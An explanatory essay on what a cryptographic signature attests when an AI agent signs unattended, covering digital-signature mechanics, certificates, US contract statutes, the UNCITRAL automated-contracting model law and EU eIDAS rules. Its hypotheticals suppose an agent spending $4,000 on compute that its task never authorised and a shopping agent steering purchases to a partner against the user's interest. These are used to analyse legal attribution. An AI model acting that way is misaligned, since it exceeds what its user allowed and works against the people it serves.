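# What a Cryptographic Signature Attests When an AI Agent Produces It

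## What does a cryptographic signature prove?

A cryptographic signature, or digital signature, is a value that a computer calculates from a piece of data with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Software projects sign releases this way, banks sign transfers, and email programs sign messages. Cryptographers proposed the technique in the 1970s as an electronic counterpart to the handwritten signature. Lawmakers, merchants and programmers have since come to take a valid digital signature to mean much the same as a handwritten one, that an identified person saw the document, meant to sign it and will answer for it.

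That reading has always been an inference, and it was reasonable as long as a person normally sat at the computer that did the signing. But AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to choose and carry out actions with little or no human review of each one, now sign code, software releases, messages and orders unattended. How much of the old reading still holds depends on how much of it rested on the mathematics rather than on people's habits.

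### How signing works

US federal agencies follow the rules in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), NIST being the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST approves three algorithms, RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. Their mathematics differs, but the steps are nearly the same:

1. The signer obtains a key pair, which is two mathematically related values. The private key stays secret. The public key can go to anyone.
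2. The signer's computer runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the message. (EdDSA omits this step and takes in the message itself.)
3. The computer combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels alongside the message.
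4. The verifier's computer calculates a fresh digest from the message that arrived, and tests it against the signature with the public key.

Small numbers are enough to show how RSA signing works. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, together with a public exponent, e = 3. The private exponent is d = 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Suppose the digest is 4. The signature is then 4⁷ mod 33, the remainder of 16,384 after division by 33, which is 16. The verifier computes 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the message so that its digest became 5, the check would fail because 4 does not equal 5.

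Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, so NIST requires n to be at least 2,048 bits long, or more than 600 decimal digits. (Real RSA schemes also pad the digest before the calculation.) A valid signature proves that the private key was used, assuming nobody can forge a signature without it, and NIST does not expect that assumption to hold for its three algorithms against a large quantum computer. According to NIST, a failed check shows only that the signature does not verify for that data under that key, not whether the data is correct.

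*Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) compares digital signatures with an older method, message authentication codes, in which Alice and Bob share one secret key. If Bob receives a message with a correct code that he did not compute himself, he knows that Alice did. But he cannot convince a judge, because he could have computed it too. A digital signature solves this problem because Bob and the judge can check it without being able to produce it. Cryptographers call the result non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny having done or authorised something.

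### How a key gets a name

A public key is a number, and nothing in it identifies a person. NIST gives the example of a stranger who makes a working key pair, signs a message with it and claims the signature is the US President's. The signature would verify, so the forger can succeed without breaking the mathematics if somebody believes the key belongs to the President.

Certificates exist to prevent this. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet's standard for certificates, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, which may be a person or a system. A certification authority, an organisation that vouches for such bindings, signs the certificate with its own key. The verifier checks that signature too, and may need another certificate for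 the authority's key, continuing up the chain to a key that the verifier's software already trusts. Each certificate has an expiry date, and the authority can revoke it earlier if, for example, someone steals the private key.

So a certificate is another signed claim, only as reliable as the checking behind it. Under the same standard, the authority may have tested whether the applicant could answer a challenge with the private key, or it may have accepted the applicant's assertion of holding the key. Cooper and colleagues advise users to read the authority's certificate policy before relying on a certificate, but they set no legally binding rules or duties. The checking sometimes fails. In January 2001, the authority VeriSign issued two software-signing certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who had falsely claimed to work there. Any program signed with the matching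 private keys would have passed every mathematical test.

NIST calls the calculation alone "verification." "Validation" also requires assurances that the claimed signatory is the one named in the certificate, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the signatory possessed the private key when signing. If an authority does not test for possession, an impostor can have their own name attached to someone else's public key and then claim that person's messages as their own.

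People can also tie a key to a name without a certificate. Ellison and Schneier suggested that two businesses could list their keys in a paper contract. Either way, the link comes from something people did, and the signature adds nothing to it.

### Six claims people read into a valid signature

It helps to lay out the usual reading of a signature as a ladder, with the claim nearest to the mathematics at the bottom of the climb:

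1. Someone or something applied this key to these bytes.
2. The key belongs to this name.
3. The named party controlled the key.
4. That party knew the content.
5. That party meant to sign it.
6. That party had the authority to sign it.

Verifying a signature supports only the claim that the private key was used to sign those bytes. A certificate supports the link between the key and a name, but this link is only as reliable as the certificate authority's checks.

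Control of a key depends on where it is stored and who can make a device use it. NIST defines a key's owner as the party authorised to use it, but anyone who has the key can produce a valid signature. Ellison and Schneier point out that malicious code on the computer between Alice and her key can sign without her knowledge. Even if she must approve each signature with a fingerprint, the code can wait until she approves one and then submit its own message in place of hers. Tamper-resistant hardware stops a thief from copying the key but does not prevent this substitution.

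A signature is even weaker evidence that the signer knew what the document said. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, Schneier (2000) describes signing his own email with the encryption program PGP. He chose a menu item, typed a passphrase and clicked "OK". He had to trust that the program then signed the message on the screen and not some other message. A judge who sees Alice's ink on a page knows that she handled the page, but cannot tell from a digital signature whether she ever saw the document. Schneier's remedy was a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard. This might well work, but the claim that Alice saw the text would then depend on the engineering of the device.

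Some signatures cover data that nobody is supposed to read. Many systems log a user in by sending a random string for the user's key to sign. A contributor to the informal mailing-list archive *Misc AADS & X9.59 Discussions* warns against using the same key for logins and documents. A dishonest server could send the digest of a contract instead of a random string, and the user's computer would sign it automatically.

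The law has its own tests of intention, which determine when a mark counts as a person's assent, and no algorithm performs them. Intending to sign is also different from having the authority to sign. An employee may own the key, read the order, and mean to sign it, but still exceed the employer's purchasing limit.

The upper claims on the ladder do not all depend on the ones beneath them. A manager who tells an assistant to renew the usual supply contract has authorised a signature on a text that the manager never reads, so a person can authorise a signature without knowing what the document says. This matters for AI agents because their users typically approve a task and never see the documents involved.

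Wayner (2000), replying to Schneier on the same mailing list, agreed that the problems Schneier listed were real but thought he went much too far in concluding that digital signatures are not signatures. This objection has some merit. Schneier allowed that digital signatures are useful where little money is at stake, or where it is enough to know which computer signed. If people rarely let others use their keys, and signing programs nearly always sign what they display, a valid signature is decent evidence that the key's owner saw and meant the text. But the strength of that evidence depends on how people and programs usually behave, so it drops when their behaviour changes, even though every signature still verifies.

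Schneier and Ellison worried about viruses and intruders, which are exceptional cases. When an AI agent signs, there is normally no person present, and the key's owner arranged it that way. This makes it harder to say what "control" of a key means. A developer who lets an agent use a key keeps some control, because they can take the key back, but they don't decide on each use.

### Who is involved when an agent signs

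*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the term "AI agent" for systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Such a system consists of a language model and software that gives it memory, tools, and ways to plan. The tools let the agent use outside services, and can even let it present a user's credentials to complete a payment. Signing can be another tool. The model produces a command, the surrounding software runs it, and an ordinary signing program computes the signature with a key that the model never needs to handle.

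An agent's signature involves four roles, which are easy to confuse. The user is the person or organisation that the agent takes instructions from and acts for. The operator deploys and runs the agent, including its tools, settings and keys. The model provider trains or serves the AI model inside the agent. The relying party checks the signature and then acts on it. One party can hold more than one role. For example, a developer who installs an agent on a laptop and gives it a key is both user and operator. When a company hosts coding agents for customers, the company is the operator and each customer is a user.

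The technical standards never required a human signer. NIST counts devices and processes among the entities that can generate a signature, and Cooper and colleagues expect processes as well as people to hold certificates. An agent could therefore have its own key and certificate. NIST had still not settled how that should work in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public for advice on a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to issue and revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation. These questions concern control and authority, and the cryptography in use for decades does not resolve them.

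### Three meanings of "agent"

In 1897, the English judge Lord Herschell remarked that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'", a line Kolt quotes. The word has since gained two more meanings.

Computer scientists use "agent" to mean software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and AI agents are agents in this sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes such software as a tool that adds to what a person can do, whereas a legal agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for.

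Agency law governs relationships in which one person acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent or a company's buyer does. Kolt takes the definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law. The agent and the person represented, called the principal, must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A comment in the *Restatement* rules out computer programs as either principals or agents and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt reports that this is the apparent consensus, though the comment includes the qualifier "at present", and a number of scholars would already apply agency law to software.

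US statutes use the term "electronic agent". It appears in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws recommended to every state. The definition in the Maine Legislature's *LD 2557* begins with "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means used independently" and goes on to cover means that act without review by an individual. It doesn't mention intelligence or consent. A script that reorders printer paper when stocks run low meets the definition, and an AI agent appears to as well. Meeting it doesn't make either one an agent under agency law.

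### A commit, a release and a purchase

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a software library, a package of code that other programs use. The agent finds the fault and rewrites the code. Over the next hour, it produces three signatures without the developer checking any of them first.

The agent records its changes as a commit, an entry in the project's history, and signs the commit with the developer's private key. Anyone who checks the signature against the developer's public key gets the same result as if the developer had typed every line. Then the agent triggers a release. An automated build service packages the new version and signs the package, and other people's computers check that signature before they install the package. Meanwhile, the agent also buys $4,000 of machine capacity from a seller to run its tests, and accepts the seller's terms.

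That acceptance is an electronic signature, the broader legal category that includes typed names and clicks as well as digital signatures. It may involve no private key, in which case even the lowest claim on the ladder becomes a question about which account sent the click and what the seller's records show.

The commit carries the developer's name and was signed with the developer's key, but it is unclear whether the developer controlled the key while the agent was using it, whether knowing the task counts as knowing the change, and whether asking for a fix amounts to intending to sign this one. The release was signed by a build service that would have packaged whatever it received, so it is unclear whose knowledge and intention that signature could represent. No person read the terms of the purchase, and it is far from obvious that an instruction to fix a library carries authority to spend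 4,000 dollars. But the seller saw a customer account accept its standard terms, and may have had no way to tell that an agent was using it.

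## Does contract law treat an agent's signature as its user's?

Mostly it does, at least for deciding whether a contract exists. US statutes written around 2000 treat software that acts unattended as a tool of the person who uses it, so the company that sold the $4,000 of machine capacity can probably hold the developer to the order. It is less clear whether the agent's click was the developer's *signature*, because the same statutes define a signature by a person's intent to sign, and no person had any intent about that order.

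### The American rules

The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, with what the law firm Proskauer describes as minor variations. It lets electronic records and signatures serve in place of paper ones and leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It covers only dealings between two or more persons in business, commerce or government, and only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behavior. The purchase is covered, but the developer's signed commit probably is not, unless the developer was, for example, delivering work to a paying client.

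UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process linked to a record and "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign ...". "Person" covers companies and other legal entities, but not software. The technology doesn't matter, so even a voice on an answering machine can be a signature.

Intent does matter. In its official comments on the act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws points out that someone may use a private key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign". A digital signature made that way would pass every mathematical check but would not be an electronic signature in law. The Conference also mentions cases in which some courts held that a fax's letterhead was the sender's signature, because the sender had adopted it to authenticate the fax. Other courts found no such intention and held that the letterhead was not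 a signature.

Section 9 deals with attribution, the step of treating a record or signature as a particular person's. It makes a record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The Commissioners explain that a person's acts include those of human agents and of electronic agents, and they give three examples of a purchase order with the person's name on it:

- The person types the name.
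- An employee types it, with authority to do so.
- The person's computer, programmed to reorder goods when inventory data falls within certain parameters, issues the order by itself.

They write that in all three cases both the order and the signature belong to the person. They admit this may seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure nobody would attribute an order to a machine instead of the person operating or programming it. Attribution doesn't settle the signature's effect, which Section 9 leaves to the context, any agreement between the parties and other law.

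Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. According to the Commissioners, this defeats any argument that a contract fails because no human had the necessary intention when it was formed. They explain that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

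The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which Proskauer quotes, likewise bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". But E-SIGN has no test for when an action is attributable, so other law decides that question. In most states that law is UETA, which E-SIGN lets a state apply in its place. New York's signature statute has no provision on electronic agents, and Proskauer suggests that a court there might turn to E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

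### The agent as a tool

All these provisions treat an electronic agent as a tool. The Commissioners reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". This sensibly described the ordering systems of 1999. In one of their examples, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier whenever the data it receives falls within pre-programmed limits. It could order only what a person had already decided to buy, so each order was indirectly that person's act.

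The Commissioners assumed that a machine performs only within its preset programming, but thought that artificial intelligence might, within the act's useful life, produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly".

It isn't clear what they expected courts to do, and the comment is compatible with two rulings. A court might hold that an AI agent is still an electronic agent, only a more capable one, and that its user is bound as before. Or it might hold that software which works out its own steps is no longer a mere tool, which would weaken the reason for binding the user. The first seems more likely, since the definition depends on the absence of human review and doesn't require the software to be predictable.

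Proskauer asks what happens if intention flows from "programming and use" but different people do the programming and the using. The car maker controlled both. With an AI agent, the model provider and the operator determine most of how it behaves, and the user may contribute one sentence. A company could, for instance, build a shopping agent that favours a partner's shop even when the user would get a better deal elsewhere. Proskauer doubts that such a conflict would be enough to free the user from a purchase, but expects harder cases as the programmer's and user's intentions diverge further. Its doubt seems right, because the seller didn't cause the conflict and the user chose the agent.

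States also differ in how explicitly their statutes treat an electronic agent as a tool. The uniform text of section 9 refers only to "the act of the person", and Massachusetts enacted that wording in *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*. The extension to electronic agents is in the comments, which courts may find persuasive but no legislature enacted. Arizona's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* puts the extension in the statute, making a record or signature attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person or the person's electronic agent".

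The two versions give the same result for the car maker, but they might give different results when an AI agent does something its user never expected. A user in Massachusetts could argue that a surprise purchase was not "the act of the person", and ask the court to confine the comment to machines that follow preset rules. In Arizona the user would have to argue that the software was not an electronic agent, or that it was somebody else's. That argument is weak for an agent on the user's own laptop and somewhat stronger for one that another company hosts. Neither version changes what a signature is, because section 9 assumes there was a signature and identifies whose it was.

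### Where could the intent come from?

Under UETA, a signature requires a person who intended to sign the record. The developer did not know the seller's terms existed when the agent accepted them. Section 14 allows a contract to form despite this, but the definition of a signature has no matching exception.

In many disputes the gap won't matter, because most contracts don't need a signature. It can matter under a statute of frauds, which makes certain contracts, such as sales of land, unenforceable without a signed writing. A seller in such a case could lose even after proving that the parties had a deal.

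The Commissioners evidently thought that the reordering computer's purchase order carried its owner's signature, which requires intent on the owner's part. Their comment on section 14 suggests that the owner formed this intent when setting up the machine and putting it to use. This works well for the reordering computer, since somebody at the company chose the goods and the stock level and meant every such order to bind the company.

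A user's instruction is harder to treat as intent to sign when it is vague or the agent gets it wrong. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and ends up with 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The user intended to buy dog food, but it is a stretch to say that the user intended to sign that order. If an employee had misheard the same request, the employee would have meant to sign the order for 101, and a court could consider whether the employer was responsible for it. Software supplies no such intent, so the intent to sign has to come from the user's general wish to buy dog food.

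The wording of the definition offers a way around this, because a person can sign by *adopting* a *process* as well as by executing a symbol. The Commissioners explain that a customer who clicks "I agree" has adopted the website's ordering process, intending to be associated with the resulting record. Someone who connects an agent to a shop account and a payment card might likewise adopt the agent's checkout routine as a way of signing. On this reading, the user has to intend the routine to count as signing but doesn't have to foresee each order.

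One could object that a customer who clicks is looking at the order, and that the definition requires an intent to sign "the record", not whatever records may turn up later. The fax cases weaken this objection somewhat, because some courts found that a firm had adopted its letterhead as a signature even though it designed the letterhead before seeing the faxes that would carry it.

But adoption covers only the purpose for which the user set up the process. A developer who gives an agent a key for logging in to a server has adopted a way of getting access. If the agent then uses the key on a contract, the Commissioners' remark about private keys suggests that the developer has not signed anything.

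Many contract lawyers would look at outward appearances instead. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which the Commissioners quote, describes an agreement as a "manifestation of mutual assent", so agreement usually depends on what each side's conduct conveyed to the other. An agent's click looks to the seller like any other customer's click. Recent appellate rulings on websites fit this approach. According to the National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026), courts enforce online terms when users get reasonably conspicuous notice of them and then clearly manifest assent through some action.

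Appearances alone don't establish that the user agreed, however. A click by a thief with a stolen password looks the same as the user's own, so the seller still has to show whose assent it was. Notice of the terms is also a problem. Courts have been reluctant to strike down standard online terms, on the theory that the user could have read them before going ahead. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that this defence weakens when the user was never on the page where the terms appeared, but still expects courts to be slow to throw out standard terms wholesale. And a seller that can tell it is dealing with software can hardly claim it thought a person was reading.

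Once the seller has shown whose agent it was, appearances and section 14 are probably enough to establish that a contract exists. Adoption looks like the most defensible account of the signature. It requires no fiction about what the user had in mind at the moment of the click, and it has a usable limit because it covers only the kinds of record that the user set the agent up to sign.

This still leaves some doubt about which terms the user accepted. The act of assent might be the user's original instruction, a standing setting, the agent's click or the payment authorisation. Patel notes that these can be days or weeks apart, and the terms can change in between. In one of Patel's examples, a household agent buys a replacement product, and the merchant's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. A court could easily find that the user agreed to buy the product, but whether the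 user also agreed to the subscription depends on which act the court treats as assent and how much choice the user left to the agent.

### The courts so far

No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether an AI agent's acceptance of terms counts as its user's assent. Patel's April 2026 analysis relies on general doctrine and cites no such case.

The nearest ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals issued on 4 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals ruling on how federal law applies to agentic AI. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a lower court ordered Perplexity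 to keep the assistant off Amazon's site during the case.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool. Requests to Amazon came from the user's browser, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

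This is the Commissioners' 1999 reasoning applied to an actual AI agent, and a seller will surely cite the decision. But the judges were interpreting a statute about computer access at a preliminary stage of the case, and they did not have to decide who had agreed to what. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion as finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity. A court could therefore distinguish an agent that works for an hour on a single request and contacts the seller from a hosting company's server. The panel also noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026).

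### The UN model law

UETA's drafters had ordering systems in mind and considered future AI only briefly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took AI into account when it adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states may enact, in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with a Guide to Enactment, a commentary for lawmakers and judges.

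It applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without a person having to review what it does, and it expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which may give different outputs for the same input. An AI agent clearly qualifies, without the guesswork that UETA's definition requires.

Under article 5, a court may not treat a contract as invalid, or refuse to enforce it, on the "sole ground" that no human checked or took part in the steps that formed it. This also applies to a single step, such as an offer or an acceptance. A court can still refuse enforcement for other reasons, such as an agreement between the parties that a human must take part, or a consumer law that restricts automated sales.

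Article 7 governs attribution, and works in this order:

1. If the parties to the contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. If they have not, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences, including liability.

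UNCITRAL's Guide explains that the fallback rule attributes the action to the person with the strongest link to it, judged objectively. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the customs of the trade or the parties' own past practice. The person need not have known about the system's individual operations, and the court need not determine their actual state of mind.

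The Guide takes the tool view further than UETA's comments do. Its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would infer that a system has a will. They also dropped the assumption, in earlier UNCITRAL texts, that the parties program or operate the systems themselves or have someone do it for them. The Model Law accounts for people using systems that third parties run and that the users can barely control. This partly answers Proskauer's complaint about UETA, because a system's actions are now attributed to whoever uses it, regardless of who programmed it.

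It does not solve the puzzle about intent. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was that a court could find a party's state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. This is nearly the same as the Commissioners' "programing and use". The drafters left the rule out, mainly because national laws treat intention and knowledge in so many different ways, and relied on judges to decide what matters in each case.

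So the problem comes back wherever a law requires a signature. A note that UNCITRAL's secretariat prepared in May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026), restates the Commission's general rule on signatures. The signing method must identify the person and must also indicate "the person's intention in respect of the information". A country with both rules could attribute an agent's order to the user under article 7 and then still have to ask whether the agent's mark indicated any intention of the user's. The secretariat also suggests that article 7 might become the default rule for messages from automated systems outside contracts, which could bring in some of the other things that agents sign. (European law treats signatures differently, and has a separate category for marks that express no individual's assent.)

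None of this has legal force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but whether any has enacted it remains unconfirmed. UNCITRAL (2026) maintains the authoritative list of enactments in its overview of the status of its texts, dated April 2026. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had spread to more than 90 states by 2024, so slow early uptake of the new law would be a poor guide to its eventual adoption. The Commonwealth now has its own model law on digital trade, which is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the 2024 Model Law, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

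### The $4,000 order under both sets of rules

Under UETA, the developer's agent and the seller's ordering system would both be electronic agents, so they could form a contract even though nobody read the terms. A court would then ask whether the order was the developer's act. The developer installed the agent, gave it the task and left it able to buy things. If the agent is treated as a tool, that is probably enough to make the order the developer's act, and Arizona's statute leads to the same conclusion.

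The developer's best reply is that nobody authorised the agent to spend money. If a human assistant had placed the order, the seller would have to show that the assistant had authority or that the developer had made it appear so. Taken literally, the tool view rules out this reply, because a tool has no authority to exceed. People could then be worse off using software than hiring an assistant, which is an odd result.

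The Commissioners' examples may leave room for a developer to avoid being bound by an agent's order. In those examples, computers order goods within parameters that the company has set, and the Commissioners never discuss an order outside those parameters. A developer who had set a $500 ceiling in the agent's payment settings could argue that a $4,000 order was not the developer's act. A developer who had only typed "keep it cheap" would have a weaker argument, and one who had set no limit would have a very weak one.

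Whether the developer also *signed* depends on how the agent got access to the account. If the developer saved a payment card there so the agent could rent machines when its tests needed them, the developer adopted that checkout process, and the click looks like a signature. If the agent found a session that the developer had opened to read usage reports and left open, the account is closer to a key used only for access. The seller may not need a signature anyway, since contracts for short rentals of computing capacity don't usually require one.

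Under the Model Law, article 5 would stop the developer from disputing the order merely because no human had reviewed it. The court would then look for an agreed procedure. Sellers' terms often provide that any order from an account counts as the customer's. If the developer accepted such terms in person when opening the account, they probably settle the matter. But if the agent opened the account itself during that same hour, it was the agent that accepted the terms. The seller could then rely on the clause only by assuming what it had to prove, that the acceptance was the developer's. A careful court would apply the fallback rule instead.

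There, nearly everything points to the developer, who deployed the agent, could change its settings and got the benefit of the tests. The developer might insist on the words "for that purpose", and argue that the purpose was to fix a library and not to buy machine time. This reading seems too narrow. The Guide does not require users to know about individual operations, and article 7 rules out surprise as the sole ground for denying attribution. Running tests is also an ordinary part of fixing software. (An optional article on unexpected actions might still limit what the seller can do with the order.)

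The result is less certain if another company hosts the agent. That company would have deployed the system and would control most of its settings, but the developer would still benefit. The Guide is meant to keep attribution from depending on who operates a system, and it anticipates that customers will use services run by others, so a court would probably still attribute the agent's actions to the developer. But the court would have to give more weight to benefit than to control, and the Guide does not rank the factors.

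## Can an AI agent make a signature under European law?

An AI agent cannot sign in its own name, because EU law reserves signatures for human beings and seals for organisations. An agent can still trigger the process that produces a person's signature or a company's seal, and the legal status of the result depends largely on who controlled the key. The most valuable kind of signature requires the signatory to have "sole control" of the key, which is doubtful once an agent can sign unattended. A seal has looser requirements and implies less, so it suits an agent better, but consumers cannot have one.

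### Signatures for people, seals for organisations

Regulation 910/2014, usually called eIDAS, governs electronic signatures in the EU, which overhauled it in 2024 with Regulation 2024/1183. Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) reproduces the amended text. The regulation defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature", and an electronic signature as data that accompanies other data and is used by the signatory "to sign".

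eIDAS doesn't define signing. US statutes build a person's intent into the definition of a signature, whereas eIDAS leaves the formation and validity of contracts to other EU and national law. For a basic electronic signature, such as a typed name or a click, the only test is whether a human being used it to sign. Whether Europeans "use" a mark that their agent made while they were at lunch is about as uncertain as it is in the United States.

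The higher levels have stricter tests. Under article 26, an advanced signature must meet four conditions:

- It is uniquely linked to the signatory.
- It is capable of identifying the signatory.
- The signatory can, "with a high level of confidence", use the data that creates it "under his sole control". In practice this data is the private key.
- Anyone can detect a later change to the signed data.

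A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified signing device and based on a qualified certificate. Only a qualified trust service provider, a company that a national authority supervises, can issue such a certificate, and it must first check the person's identity.

The creator of a seal is always a legal person, such as a company or a university. A seal is meant to ensure the "origin and integrity" of the data it accompanies. The conditions for an advanced seal closely follow those for an advanced signature, except that the organisation needs only "control" of the key, while a signatory needs "sole control".

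| Mark | Who creates it | Control of the key | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic signature | A human being | No condition | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified |
| Advanced signature | A human being | Sole control | As above, and public services that ask for this level must accept it in the standard formats |
| Qualified signature | A human being | Sole control | Equivalent to a handwritten signature |
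| Advanced seal | An organisation | Control | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified |
| Qualified seal | An organisation | Control | The law presumes that the data is intact and its origin correct |

### When an agent uses a remote signing service

Qualified signatures used to depend on a smart card attached to the signer's computer. Now a trust service provider can keep the key in a certified device. Suppose Anna, a consultant in Vienna, wants to sign a contract this way. Her software sends the contract's digest to the provider. Anna then authenticates, say with a PIN and her phone, to a component that triggers the signature in the provider's device. Biometric Update's *New ETSI standard allows for remote signing with identification only* calls this component the signature authentication module. Anna never holds the key, so "sole control" can only mean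 that nobody else can use it to sign.

eIDAS allows this arrangement only if the company managing the key is a qualified trust service provider. A business that hosts AI agents therefore can't simply store Anna's qualified key among the agent's other credentials. But it could store her PIN.

If the agent only drafts the contract and submits the request, and Anna authenticates, she keeps sole control. The agent has only done what an assistant does by leaving a letter on her desk for her to sign.

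It is different if Anna gives the agent the PIN and access to her phone, so that it can authenticate by itself. She could argue that "sole" excludes other people but not her own tools, since nobody thinks a password manager that stores a PIN shares control with its owner. She could add that article 26 requires that the signatory *can* use the key under sole control, which sounds like a test of the signing system rather than of what she did with it on a particular day.

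I don't think either argument works well for an AI agent.

 

A password manager releases the PIN when its owner unlocks it, whereas the agent chooses what to sign and when. Article 32, on validating qualified signatures, requires that the conditions of article 26 "were met at the time of signing", so it isn't enough that the system would have given Anna sole control if she had used it as intended. The Regulation also defines strong user authentication by factors such as something "only the user knows", but if Anna gives her PIN to a hosted agent, the agent's operator can know it too.

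So Anna probably doesn't have sole control when an agent signs for her, and the case against it is strongest when another company runs the agent. Her best case would be a program on her own computer with one narrow task, such as signing her timesheet every Friday. Even then, a court would have to accept that "sole" control allows the use of tools, which the text leaves open.

Without sole control, the signature is not advanced, so it can't be qualified either, and it loses its automatic equivalence to a handwritten signature. It would still pass validation, because the software can check the certificate, the device and the digest, but not who entered the PIN. Article 32 even presumes that the conditions are met when the validation follows the official standards. For less common signature formats that public bodies must accept, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/248* (2026) similarly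 says that the validation method may confirm a signature only if the article 26 conditions were met at the time of signing, but it doesn't explain how software could establish sole control.

The sole control requirement is easier to meet if the agent prepares forty supplier contracts and Anna authenticates once to sign them all, without reading them. Only Anna could activate the key, and she did. Article 26 does not require her to read anything, and Annex II to the Regulation requires only that a signing device not prevent the signatory from seeing the data before signing. All forty signatures are therefore probably qualified, much as if she had signed a stack of paper contracts unread. Even for qualified signatures, the strictest kind in EU law, the test is control of the key, and the signatory's knowledge of the text is a matter for contract law.

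This assumes that the forty contracts were final before Anna authenticated. If she instead opened a one-hour session in which the agent could submit whatever it produced, she would in effect be lending it the key for an hour, and the objections to sharing the PIN would apply again.

The rules for remote signing devices do not resolve these cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025), which applies from 19 August 2027, repeats that signatories should have sole control and creators of seals should have control. It requires providers to meet a technical standard, ETSI TS 119 431-1, with changes on matters such as staff training, quarterly vulnerability scans, firewalls and approved cryptography. The Commission mentions neither AI agents nor software that authenticates in the signatory's place, and it sets no limit on how many documents one authentication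 may cover. A provider could ban agents in its terms of service, but it could not tell from a correct PIN whether the signatory or an agent had entered it.

### The case for seals

Organisations can avoid most of this difficulty by using seals. A company's billing system can seal thousands of invoices overnight without implying that a manager read each one. Slides on business wallets from Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, explain that automation is needed because business processes "cannot depend on human wallet interaction".

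An AI agent fits into this arrangement fairly easily. The organisation needs control of the sealing key but not sole control, so it can let several employees and systems use it. It would still have to limit the agent's access and be able to withdraw it, because a company that could not stop its agent from using the key would hardly control it.

The main argument for treating an agent's mark as a seal is that a seal is evidence only of where data came from and that it hasn't been altered, and a machine can provide that evidence unattended. Suppose the developer with the software library worked for a company in the EU. The build service could put the company's seal on the new release to show customers that the package came from the company and that nobody had altered it since. The agent could have the $4,000 order sealed too, which would give the seller good evidence of which company the order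 came from without implying that a person had read the terms.

An order that carries a seal can still bind the company. eIDAS leaves that question to contract law, and a court might find that the company assented by deciding to let the agent buy things, much as the American and UNCITRAL rules attribute an agent's order to its user.

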